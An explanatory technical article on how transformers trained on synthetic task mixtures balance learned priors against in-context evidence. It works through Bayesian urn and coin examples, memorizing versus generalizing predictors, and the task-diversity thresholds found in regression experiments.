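# How transformers trained on mixtures of synthetic tasks weigh prior knowledge against context

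## What does it mean for a transformer to weigh a prior against its context?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Today's large language models are built on transformers. Each prediction depends partly on what the network learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and partly on the context, the symbols it has just read. The balance between the two is hard to measure in a language model because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for the next word of an English text. Researchers therefore train small transformers on sequences from coins, urns, regression problems and Markov chains (random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). For these sequences, they can use probability theory to calculate the correct predictions and compare them with the network's output.

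Suppose an urn holds balls in V colours, in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The network receives the colours so far and must give a probability for each colour of the next ball. Suppose there are two colours and the first two balls are red. A forecaster who starts out thinking the urn is equally likely to be three-quarters red or one-quarter red should put the chance of a third red ball at 70%. A forecaster who starts out thinking every proportion of red is equally likely should put it at 75%. They disagree after seeing the same two balls because they started with different beliefs about which urns were possible.

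### How a transformer turns a context into a forecast

Researchers call the symbols tokens; in the urn case each colour is one token. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the basic arrangement, next-token prediction: tokens go in, and a probability for every token in the vocabulary comes out. Inside the network, each position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a learned code for the token at that position. Every layer performs two operations and adds both results to the vector:

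new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and brings in a weighted average of the information at those positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

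*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this design that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. For the urn, this means that information about earlier balls can reach the current position only through attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the context delivers an average of the colour codes, which contains the proportions of the colours. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which attention only averages and feed-forward networks do the rest of the computation. Averaging discards the order of the draws, which does not affect the correct forecast. It also discards the number of draws, t, which the forecast depends on because ten reds out of twenty are weaker evidence than a hundred out of two hundred. A network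 has to recover t another way, for instance from its position codes.

In in-context learning, a model adapts its predictions to the examples in its input while its weights stay unchanged. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for contexts made of input–output pairs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies it more broadly to any use of the context that reduces prediction error, and the urn fits this broader usage.

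### Training on a fixed collection of tasks

A task is one rule for generating sequences, such as drawing from one urn with particular proportions. Wurgaft and colleagues put the experiments on task mixtures into the following common form.

1. Choose a source distribution over tasks. For urns this is usually the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every set of proportions is equally likely.
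2. Draw D tasks from the source once, and freeze them. D is the task diversity.
3. For each training sequence, pick one of the D tasks at random and generate T tokens from it. The network receives the tokens but no label for the task.
4. Adjust the weights to improve the forecasts.
5. Test the network on new sequences from the D stored tasks (in-distribution) and on sequences from tasks newly drawn from the same source (out-of-distribution).

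In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) draw fresh sequences at every training step, so their networks see the same tasks repeatedly but never the same sequence twice. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) train for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. With D = 64 tasks, that gives about two million different sequences per task. In this literature, "memorizing" therefore means retaining the tasks, since retaining individual sequences would be of no use.

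The networks are small. For urns, Wurgaft and colleagues use a one-layer transformer with one attention head and vectors of 64 numbers, and vary D from 4 to 4,096. Raventós and colleagues use linear regression, where a task is a hidden vector of weights w, the context lists inputs x with targets w·x plus noise, and the source is a Gaussian distribution over w. In the Markov-chain version, a task is a table of the probabilities of moving from one symbol to another.

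### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The 70% in the opening example comes from a short calculation. Call the urn that is three-quarters red A and the other one B.

The prior is the probability of each task before any of the context is known, here one half for A and one half for B. The likelihood of a task is the probability that it would produce the observed context. Two reds in a row have probability 9/16 under A and 1/16 under B. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each task after the context: 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The posterior predictive is the forecast that averages over the tasks with those weights, 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. In general:

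p(task | context) = p(task) × p(context | task) / p(context)

p(next | context) = Σ p(task | context) × p(next | task, context), summed over tasks

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a task with prior probability zero keeps posterior probability zero whatever the context contains. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that no prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor optimal on a task that demands behaviour unlike anything in its prior; that requires changing the weights. Prompting can also fail on a mixture of tasks that are each in the prior. If a predictor is trained on coins of every bias, no prompt makes its forecasts optimal for an even mixture of two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, because its posterior narrows towards a single bias as evidence comes in.

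### Why training favours the Bayesian forecast

Training only reduces these networks' log loss, and nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. If a network gives probability q to the token that then appears, the loss is −log q, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The posterior predictive provably has the lowest average log loss of all forecasts.

Fix one context, say two reds, and imagine an endless supply of training sequences. Among those that begin with this context, a fraction p(x) continues with token x. A network that forecasts q(x) has an average loss on them of

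−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which does not depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best forecast is p(x).

Among the sequences that open with two reds, the share from each urn is that urn's posterior probability, by Bayes' rule. Within each share, the next ball follows that urn's proportions. Averaging the urns' proportions, weighted by these shares, gives the posterior predictive, so this is p(x). The same reasoning holds for every other context, which completes the proof.

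With urns A and B, 70% of the sequences that begin with two reds continue with a third. A forecast of 70% therefore has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), compared with 0.617 for a forecast of 75% and 0.765 for one of 90%. When the network predicts a number under squared error, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive.

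The argument predates its use on transformers. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made it for networks with memory that train on many tasks. When tasks are drawn at random, the data already have the statistics that Bayes' rule predicts, so the network only has to fit the data. The internal states of the paper's recurrent network for coin tosses were arranged much like a grid of head and tail counts. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the argument to language models. It treats each document as having a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and the examples in a prompt concentrate the posterior on the concept they share. It assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann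 and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on artificial datasets sampled from a chosen prior. For Gaussian processes, a standard family of random functions, the transformers' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on random linear functions in 20 dimensions. After 40 examples of an unseen function, the error was below 0.001. The closest of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2, so recall of stored functions cannot explain the result.

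### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can produce any forecast for any context. Real training meets neither condition. Even eight colours and twenty draws give about 10¹⁸ possible contexts. Training covers a tiny fraction of them, and the forecasts for the rest depend on how the network generalises. For example, the stored urns could in principle produce the long runs of draws that come from a new urn, but so rarely that training has little effect on the forecasts for those runs.

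Müller and colleagues explicitly state a separate condition on the network's capacity, which is that some setting of its weights must reproduce the posterior predictive exactly. A narrow network may be unable to store the proportions of several thousand urns. Even if a suitable setting exists, gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, may not find it. Genewein and colleagues list the same obstacles, along with inputs unlike the training data, and expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

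Wakayama and Suzuki put numbers on part of this. Under squared error they split the total error into a Bayes gap, the distance between the trained network and the Bayesian predictor, and a posterior variance, the uncertainty about the task that remains for any predictor with this context. For their averaging transformer, trained on N sequences of T examples each, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

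m^(−2α/d) + m/(TN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network learns, d the dimension of one example, and α a measure of smoothness. More features allow a closer fit and require more data. The bound takes for granted that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, so it does not cover failures of optimisation. They also draw a new function for each sequence, which leaves out the effect of freezing D tasks.

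The proof also does not show how the network computes its forecasts. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) stresses that "Bayesian" here describes the function from contexts to forecasts. It does not mean that the network is uncertain about its own weights, and very different internal computations could implement the same function.

### The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

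When every sequence comes from a newly drawn task, as in the main experiments of Garg and colleagues, the source distribution is the only prior. Training on a fixed set of D tasks adds a competing prior, which assigns probability 1/D to each task in the set and zero to everything else. Wurgaft and colleagues build one ideal predictor from each prior.

The memorizing predictor M uses the stored tasks, so its forecast is a sum:

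M(next | context) = Σ p(task d | context) × p(next | task d, context), for d = 1 to D

The generalizing predictor G uses the whole source distribution, and the sum becomes an integral over every task w that the source can produce:

G(next | context) = ∫ p(w | context) × p(next | w, context) dw

For urns the integral has a simple solution. If a colour has appeared n times in t draws, its forecast is (n + 1)/(t + V), which gives the 75% of the opening example. Ortega and colleagues show the version for coins, with t + 2 below the line. (The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues prints the sequence length alone as the denominator, but the probabilities would then add up to more than one.)

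In regression, M predicts with an average of the D stored weight vectors. Each vector counts in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the context and σ² is the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Their G is ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares with a penalty on large weights. It estimates the weights as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the matrix of inputs and y is the vector of targets, and it does not use the stored tasks.

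Training sequences come only from the stored tasks, so by the log-loss argument M has the lowest expected training loss. A network that behaves like G has a higher expected loss than one that behaves like M. Raventós and colleagues call such a network non-Bayesian with respect to its training distribution, although it matches the Bayesian predictor for the source. Networks do behave like G once D is large enough.

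Both predictors have a prior and both use the context. Before the first ball, M forecasts the average proportions of its D urns, while G gives every colour 1/V. If M has stored only urns A and B, its forecast is always a weighted average of the two, so it can never put the chance of red above 75%, even after a hundred reds in a row. G would by then put it at 101/102. Behaviour is "prior-dominated" here when the context only selects among stored tasks, and "context-dominated" when the network estimates the task itself from the context. The labels don't describe how far a forecast moves, since a few balls can be enough to shift M almost entirely from one stored urn to another.

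Aswadi and colleagues infer a trained network's prior from its behaviour, because the network contains no table of prior probabilities to look up. They give the network an empty context, let it generate a long run of coin tosses from its own forecasts, and record the share of heads, which is one sample from the implicit prior. When the network had trained on coins of every bias, the samples were spread almost evenly, as they should be. Starting the run from a given context instead gives samples from the posterior. Comparing single forecasts would reveal less, because two different posteriors over urns can have the same mean and so give the same probabilities for the next ball.

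Both predictors use the context except in the classification experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. There the network must label a noisy item, and a noisy copy of the same item appears with its label earlier in the sequence. The memorizing predictor compares the item with those stored in training and does not use the context, while the generalizing predictor finds the matching item in the context and copies its label.

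## How should confidence change as evidence accumulates?

Suppose two forecasters watch the same coin. The first, the memorizing predictor for D = 2 stored coins, knows that the coin's bias (its chance of heads) is either 0.2 or 0.8 and considers the two equally likely. The second, the generalizing predictor, considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before the first toss, both put heads at 50%.

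For the two-coin forecaster, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After h heads and s tails the odds are 4^(h−s), and the two forecasts are

two stored coins: 0.2 + 0.6 × 4^(h−s) / (1 + 4^(h−s))

any bias: (h + 1) / (h + s + 2)

After five heads in five tosses, the odds for the 0.8 coin are 1,024 to 1. The two-coin forecaster gives another head a probability of 0.80, while the any-bias forecaster gives it 6/7, or about 0.86. The two-coin forecaster is less confident of another head, despite being almost certain which coin this is, because even the 0.8 coin lands tails one time in five.

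After 11 heads in 20 tosses, the order reverses. Heads lead tails by two, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the two-coin forecast is 0.76, while the any-bias forecast is 12/22, or 0.55. The two-coin forecast depends only on the lead, so 11 heads and 9 tails have the same effect as two heads in a row. That is correct if the coin is one of the two, because 9 heads and 9 tails are equally probable under both. If the coin could have any bias, those 18 tosses are good evidence that it is close to fair.

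### Uncertainty about the task and randomness in the outcome

A forecast can be unsure for two reasons. The forecaster may not know the task, and the task may itself be random. Predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the forecast is, splits exactly into these two parts:

entropy of forecast = Σ p(task | context) × entropy of task + Σ p(task | context) × KL(task ‖ forecast)

The first sum is the randomness in the outcome that would remain if the task were known. The second comes from not knowing the task. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) uses the same split, averaged over contexts, to analyse prediction loss for urns. The average of the second sum is the regret, which is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true task.

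The two coin priors are convenient to compare because they start out almost identical on this measure. Each begins with an entropy of 0.693 nats, about 0.500 from outcome randomness and 0.193 from task uncertainty. They differ in how fast the task uncertainty disappears. The table gives the average regret in nats when the true coin is drawn from the forecaster's own prior.

| Tosses seen | Two stored coins | Any bias |
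|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

No amount of context removes the other 0.500 nats. The average loss therefore levels off at that value under both priors.

Two forecasts can give the next outcome the same probability but reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The any-bias forecaster assigns heads a 50% probability both before the first toss and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the next toss is heads, that probability rises to 67% in the first case and to 50.05% in the second.

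### Confidence curves for urns

For an urn with V colours, the generalizing forecast can be rewritten as a weighted average:

(n + 1)/(t + V) = [t/(t + V)] × (n/t) + [V/(t + V)] × (1/V)

Suppose n of the first t balls are a given colour, and there are V possible colours. The predicted probability of that colour is a weighted average of the observed share n/t, with weight t/(t + V), and the uniform guess 1/V, with the remaining weight. The prior acts like V imaginary balls, one of each colour, added to the real ones. With 64 colours, the observed share doesn't reach half the weight until the 64th ball.

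The regret of this forecast is about (V − 1)/(2t). After t draws, the observed share of a colour with true proportion p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/t. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its p, so each colour contributes (1 − p)/(2t) on average. Since the proportions sum to one, the total is (V − 1)/(2t), or half a nat for each free proportion, divided by the number of draws.

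The approximation is accurate only when there are many more draws than colours. For 64 colours and 128 draws, it gives a regret of 0.25 nats, whereas the exact formula of Cagnetta and Christensen gives 0.15. A forecaster's regret before the first draw is about 0.42 nats, so more than a third of it remains after 128 draws.

The memorizing forecast depends on the posterior weights of the stored urns. If colour a has appeared n(a) times, these are

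p(urn d | context) ∝ Π p_d(a)^n(a), multiplied over the colours a

Each ball changes the log odds between the true urn and a wrong one. On average it adds KL(true ‖ wrong) in favour of the true urn, so the weight of each wrong urn shrinks exponentially. Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that two randomly drawn urns differ by 1 − 1/V nats on average, close to one nat per ball. There are D − 1 wrong urns, each with the same starting weight as the true one. Their combined weight relative to the true urn is therefore roughly

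(D − 1) × exp(−t(1 − 1/V))

This estimate falls below one once the context holds about log D nats of evidence, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of nearly e with each ball. That takes about four balls for 32 urns and about nine for 8,192. The estimate is a heuristic because it treats all pairs of urns as equally different. Two stored urns with nearly the same proportions take much longer to tell apart, although mistaking one for the other adds little error. These counts refer to balls in the context; a network needs far more training data to learn either rule.

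### Why a wider prior needs more evidence

By Bayes' rule, the log odds after the context equal the log odds before it plus the evidence. To be 99% sure of one task among D equally likely ones, a forecaster needs ln(99 × (D − 1)) nats of evidence, assuming the context counts equally against each of the others. That is 4.6 nats for two tasks and 12.9 nats for 4,096.

The total regret over a whole context is similarly limited. The memorizing predictor's total loss exceeds that of the true task by at most log D, however long the sequence. This is because the predictor gives a sequence the average of its probabilities under the D tasks. That average is at least 1/D times the probability under the true task, since the other terms cannot be negative, and taking logarithms gives the limit. For the two coins, it is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

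The generalizing predictor has no such limit. After t draws it can estimate each proportion to within about 1/√t, which amounts to picking one urn from about t^((V−1)/2) distinguishable ones. The logarithm of that number, ((V − 1)/2) × log t, keeps growing with t, and its growth per additional ball is (V − 1)/(2t), the regret found above. Estimating a new urn is therefore like identifying a stored one from a collection that gets finer with each draw.

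Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a more general result. They bound the average divergence between the true task and tasks drawn from the posterior after t observations. The part of the bound that depends on the prior is proportional to

log(1/p(true task)) / t

where p is the prior density. The result also covers sequences whose tokens depend on one another. It is an upper bound, so a particular predictor may learn faster, as the memorizing predictor does for well-separated urns.

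Since a prior must sum to one, widening it takes probability from typical tasks and gives it to unusual ones. Typical tasks then need more evidence to identify, and unusual ones need less. The evidence needed for an unusual task grows with the square of its distance from the centre under a Gaussian prior, but only with the logarithm of that distance under a Student's t prior, which has heavier tails. Azizian and Hasan tested this with transformers trained on linear regression, using priors of equal variance and a fresh task at every step. Light-tailed priors gave the lowest error when the test tasks were close to the centre of the prior, but heavy-tailed priors did better as the test tasks moved away.

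### False confidence outside the prior

These guarantees don't help the two-coin forecaster when the coin has some other bias. If the true bias is 0.55, heads will lead tails by about 100 after 1,000 tosses. The odds for the 0.8 coin will then be around 4^100, so the forecast will stay at 0.80. Its log loss will be 0.159 nats per toss higher than that of the correct forecast, while always forecasting 50% would add only 0.005. After the same 1,000 tosses, the any-bias forecaster's estimate will be very close to 0.55.

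When the true task is neither of the two stored tasks, the error grows with more context at first and then persists. The posterior settles on the stored task with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and its certainty means only that the other stored task fits even worse. This is consistent with Azizian and Hasan's theory, in which the error no longer vanishes as the context grows if the prior gives the true task no probability.

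Getting 11 heads in 20 tosses already suggests that the two-coin prior may be wrong. A 0.8 coin produces exactly that count 0.7% of the time, compared with 16% for a fair coin. The two-coin prior as a whole gives the result a probability of 0.4%, and the any-bias prior gives it 4.8%, so the data favour the wider prior by 12 to 1. Five heads in five would barely have distinguished the priors, since both give that result a probability of about one in six. A forecaster who kept both priors in play could use the 20 tosses to move towards the wider one. A forecaster restricted to the two coins can't, because both coins give the eighteen balanced tosses (nine heads and nine tails) the same low probability, which cancels out when the coins are compared.

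A large vocabulary makes the penalty for relying on the wrong urn severe. Knowing the proportions of a random 64-colour urn improves on uniform guessing by only about 0.42 nats per ball, while relying on a randomly chosen wrong urn raises the loss by about 0.98 nats relative to knowing the correct proportions. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on 32 such urns, and its loss on new urns was higher than that of uniform guessing.

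### Confidence from noisy measurements

In the Gaussian case, each token is a noisy measurement of an unknown number w. The noise has variance σ², and the prior for w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². Precision, the inverse of variance, simply adds up. The prior contributes 1/τ² and each measurement 1/σ², so after t measurements

best estimate of w = [t / (t + σ²/τ²)] × average measurement

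remaining variance of w = σ² / (t + σ²/τ²)

variance of the next measurement = σ² + σ² / (t + σ²/τ²)

The weight on the data has the same form as for urns, but σ²/τ² imaginary measurements of zero replace the V imaginary balls. Noisier measurements raise this number, and a wider prior lowers it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that the best penalty in ridge regression is the same ratio. Setting every input to 1 in ridge regression gives the formula for the estimate of w. A network that has learned the ridge rule has therefore also learned how much weight to give its examples.

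Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the prior variance is 1. The prior then carries as much weight as four measurements. The data have half the weight after 4 measurements, 80% after 16 and 90% after 36. The predicted variance of the next measurement starts at 5 and falls to 4.5, 4.2 and 4.1 at those points, but it can never go below the noise variance of 4.

A wide prior here requires more evidence only early on. As t grows, the remaining variance of w approaches σ²/t under any smooth prior of finite width, because enough measurements outweigh the prior. But a prior made of separate stored values can keep excluding the values between them, however much evidence accumulates.

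### When confidence should fall

In the Gaussian case, the stated variance depends on the number of measurements but not on their values. An outlier moves the estimate of w, yet it shrinks the variance as much as an ordinary measurement would. This follows from assuming a known noise variance and a single Gaussian prior. For coins and urns, confidence also depends on the observed outcomes, and a surprising one can correctly reduce it.

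After one head, the two-coin forecaster assigns 80% probability to the 0.8 coin and 68% to another head. If the second toss is tails, both probabilities return to 50%. A toss of either coin has 0.500 nats of entropy, so the rise in the forecast's entropy from 0.627 to 0.693 nats comes entirely from greater uncertainty about which coin it is.

With the any-bias prior, a tail after five heads lowers the forecast probability of heads from 0.86 to 0.75 and raises the forecast's entropy from 0.41 to 0.56 nats. Most of this increase comes from the expected randomness of the flip given the coin's bias, which rises from 0.35 to 0.51 nats because the tail makes strongly biased coins less plausible. The forecaster also becomes less sure of the bias, whose variance rises from 0.015 to 0.021.

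These increases are compatible with the rule that evidence reduces uncertainty, because the rule concerns averages. After five heads, the any-bias forecaster's variance for the bias is 0.015. It gives a sixth head probability 6/7, and that result would reduce the variance to 0.012. The probability-weighted average of the variance after a head and after a tail is 0.013, which is still below 0.015. Cagnetta and Christensen similarly prove that when new urns come from the source distribution, the generalizing predictor's average loss never rises as the context grows. A network whose entropy fell after every token, regardless of which token it was, would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities would differ from the correct ones.

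### Priors made of clusters

Real collections of tasks may form groups with variation inside each one, and are probably neither a short list nor one smooth spread. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a prior of this kind, in which each sequence is generated by first drawing a family of functions, such as linear ones, and then a particular function from that family. They prove that uncertainty about the family disappears exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The remaining uncertainty is limited by how hard it is to estimate a function within the true family. The forecaster first picks out a family, much as the memorizing predictor picks out an urn, and then estimates within it, as the generalizing predictor does.

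Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, work out the intermediate case for linear regression. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a typical weight vector and a typical location for the inputs, and individual tasks vary around both. The posterior is again a mixture of the same number of Gaussians, and the context changes it in two ways:

- Re-weighting changes the probability of each cluster according to how well the cluster explains the examples.
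- Shifting moves the centre of each cluster towards the function that fits the examples.

In one dimension with noise-free examples, the shift has a familiar form. If Q is the sum of the squared inputs, a centre moves the following fraction of the way to the true function:

Q / (Q + noise variance / variance within the cluster)

Each cluster's centre shifts toward the data according to the same Gaussian data weight, with the cluster's width in place of the whole prior's. Tight clusters shift slowly, while the clusters' relative weights change exponentially with the number of examples. With few examples, the predictor therefore mostly selects a cluster, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. With many examples, all the centres end up near the true function and the original clusters hardly matter, which they call task learning. The predictor becomes the memorizing one if every cluster shrinks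 to a point, and ridge regression if there is a single broad cluster.

Retrieval can select the wrong cluster, and then the error rises before it falls. Lin and Lee give a simple example with two clusters. In cluster 1, the inputs lie around +1 and the function is y = −x. In cluster 2, the inputs lie around −1 and the function is y = x. The test examples have inputs around +1 but follow y = x. Each example's input favours cluster 1 by 2 nats on average, while its label favours cluster 2 by only 1 nat because the prior assumes very noisy labels. The net evidence for cluster 1, the wrong cluster, therefore grows by about 1 nat per example.

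With no examples, the forecast still mixes the two functions. The first examples push it towards y = −x, and the error grows. The centres shift too slowly to prevent this, because the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the weights within a cluster vary by only 0.05. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1,600, and a centre needs about 800 examples to move halfway. In Lin and Lee's calculations, retrieval dominates up to about 32 examples, then learning takes over and the error falls. They prove that the error must rise like this whenever the clusters are tight enough and the most misleading cluster's function is worse than the forecast made with no examples.

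More context still helps on average, because a task like this almost never occurs under the prior and its rising error has practically no effect on the average. The true weight of +1 is 40 within-cluster standard deviations from the centre of cluster 1, which is −1, and the inputs are equally far from the centre of cluster 2. The forecaster is in the same position as the two-coin forecaster with a coin of bias 0.55, except that here the prior gives the true task a tiny probability instead of none, so enough evidence eventually corrects the mistake.

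Lin and Lee also looked for the move from retrieval to learning in GPT-4. They gave it arithmetic examples in which an unfamiliar operator stood for a + b + 1, and counted how often its answer differed from the ordinary sum and how often it differed from the rule in the examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers that differ from a + b | Answers that differ from a + b + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
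| 2 | 34% | 96% |
| 4 | 49% | 61% |
| 8 | 79% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 17% |

When given two examples of a new rule, GPT-4 mostly used ordinary addition, even though neither example fit addition. By eight examples, it usually followed the new rule. A strong prior favoring addition would produce this pattern, but nobody can write down GPT-4's prior and check the results against it.

GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, may show the same temporary rise in error. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a single example may have triggered the wrong skill. Xie and colleagues had earlier suggested that the unusual format of a prompt with examples is distracting at first. The accuracy figures fit both explanations. Lin and Lee's theory shows that a Bayesian forecaster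 can produce a temporary rise in error, but it covers only linear functions and noise-free examples, so it doesn't establish the cause in GPT-3.

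## How many training tasks does it take before a model relies on its context?

In the experiment that started this line of work, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for linear regression with eight-dimensional inputs. Additional training data moved the network towards the memorizing predictor M below that range and towards the generalizing predictor G above it. The threshold changes with the dimension of the problem and the size of the network, and later studies that measured diversity in other ways found very different thresholds.

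### The regression experiment

Raventós and colleagues used weight vectors with d = 8 dimensions and varied the number of training tasks, D, up to about a million (2²⁰). Each training sequence had 16 Gaussian inputs, and the noise in the targets had variance 0.25, about 3% of the targets' total variance. The network predicted each target from its input and all earlier input–target pairs.

Their main network used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It had 8 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. A smaller network had 4 layers and vectors of 64 numbers. After training, the researchers tested each network on stored and new tasks, measuring its squared error and how far its predictions were from those of M and G.

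Both ideal predictors first estimate the weight vector and then multiply it by the new input. Written out in full, M's estimate is

estimate = Σ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²), with Sᵢ = Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² over the context

The exponential is proportional to the likelihood of the context under stored vector i, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. With σ² = 0.25, a vector whose total error exceeds another's by 1 gets e⁻², or 14%, of the other's weight.

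In G's ridge-regression estimate, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, Xᵀy is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its target, and points roughly along w. XᵀX measures how strongly the inputs cover each direction, and its inverse corrects for uneven coverage. The term σ²I, a multiple of the identity matrix, pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the source distribution. It also ensures that the inverse exists when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

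### Where the threshold fell

Up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely followed M's. The network did as well as possible on the stored tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its error moved away from M's and towards that of ridge regression on both tests, and became much lower than M's on new tasks.

This change was gradual, so the researchers looked for the threshold in another way, by keeping D fixed and doubling, then quadrupling, the number of sequences per training step. Below 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra sequences made the network more like M, as expected, since M has the lowest training loss. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, the extra sequences moved the network's predictions closer to ridge regression instead. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same turning point. Raventós and colleagues inferred that the gradual change would become a sharp transition with unlimited data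 per task.

They also tested weight vectors on a path between two stored ones, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 training tasks, the network was as bad as M in the middle of the path. With 1,024, it was better than M but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression along the whole path, while M still failed in the middle.

The threshold moved with the setting:

| Network | Input dimension | Threshold (number of tasks) |
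|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers) | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Main (8 layers) | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Large (12 layers) | 8 | about 16,000 |
| Large (12 layers) | 16 | about 33,000 |
| Large (12 layers) | 32 | about 66,000 |

To compare dimensions, the researchers lengthened the context to 2d examples and raised the noise in proportion to the signal. The threshold then doubled each time the dimension doubled. M needs far more tasks to come close to ridge regression, because its stored vectors have to cover a space whose volume grows exponentially with dimension. At about a million tasks, the network was equally close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while M was further from it in higher dimensions.

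Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, lowered the threshold, but the networks with the strongest penalty predicted less well. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, apparently because a network with more capacity can keep memorizing as the number of tasks grows. Widening the main network had no effect, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that it already had spare capacity. For Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports two thresholds and attributes one to the speed of learning and the other, tentatively, to limited capacity.

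### Is the result "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues call the network non-Bayesian above the threshold because it departs from M. Their best evidence is that the network has a higher error than M on the tasks it trained on. More data also makes its predictions more like those of ridge regression.

Success on new tasks would have been weaker evidence, because a predictor that knows only the training tasks can sometimes handle a new one. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a transformer only on sine curves and sloping straight lines. Given data from a gently sloping sine curve, it predicted that curve fairly well. So did the exact Bayesian predictor for the training set, because an average of lines and sine curves can both slope and oscillate. They also found that a network's predictions diverged from the exact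 ones when the context was very improbable under the training distribution, where errors hardly affect the training loss. Neither point explains the regression result, because Raventós and colleagues compared the network with M directly and found the discrepancy on ordinary training tasks too.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the same behaviour as Bayesian, since G is a Bayesian predictor too. On their account, a network above the threshold updates correctly on its context but starts from a broader prior than its training set justifies. Another result from Raventós and colleagues fits this account. When they drew the weight vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution. The networks had learned the distribution's shape from a finite sample of tasks, so a built-in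 preference for ridge regression can't fully explain their behaviour.

Not every broader prior explains how well the transformer does on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested one in which the network stores each training task imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. At intermediate diversity, the transformer still did better than this predictor.

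*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) places the departure from Bayes' rule in training, and proposes "non-Bayesian pre-training" in place of "non-Bayesian in-context learning". If training were ideally Bayesian, data would gradually shift probability between possible settings of the network's weights, and the setting that fits best would eventually become the most probable. A network that stays with ridge regression has not made that shift. The paper cautions, however, that training by gradient descent may not follow any such Bayesian account.

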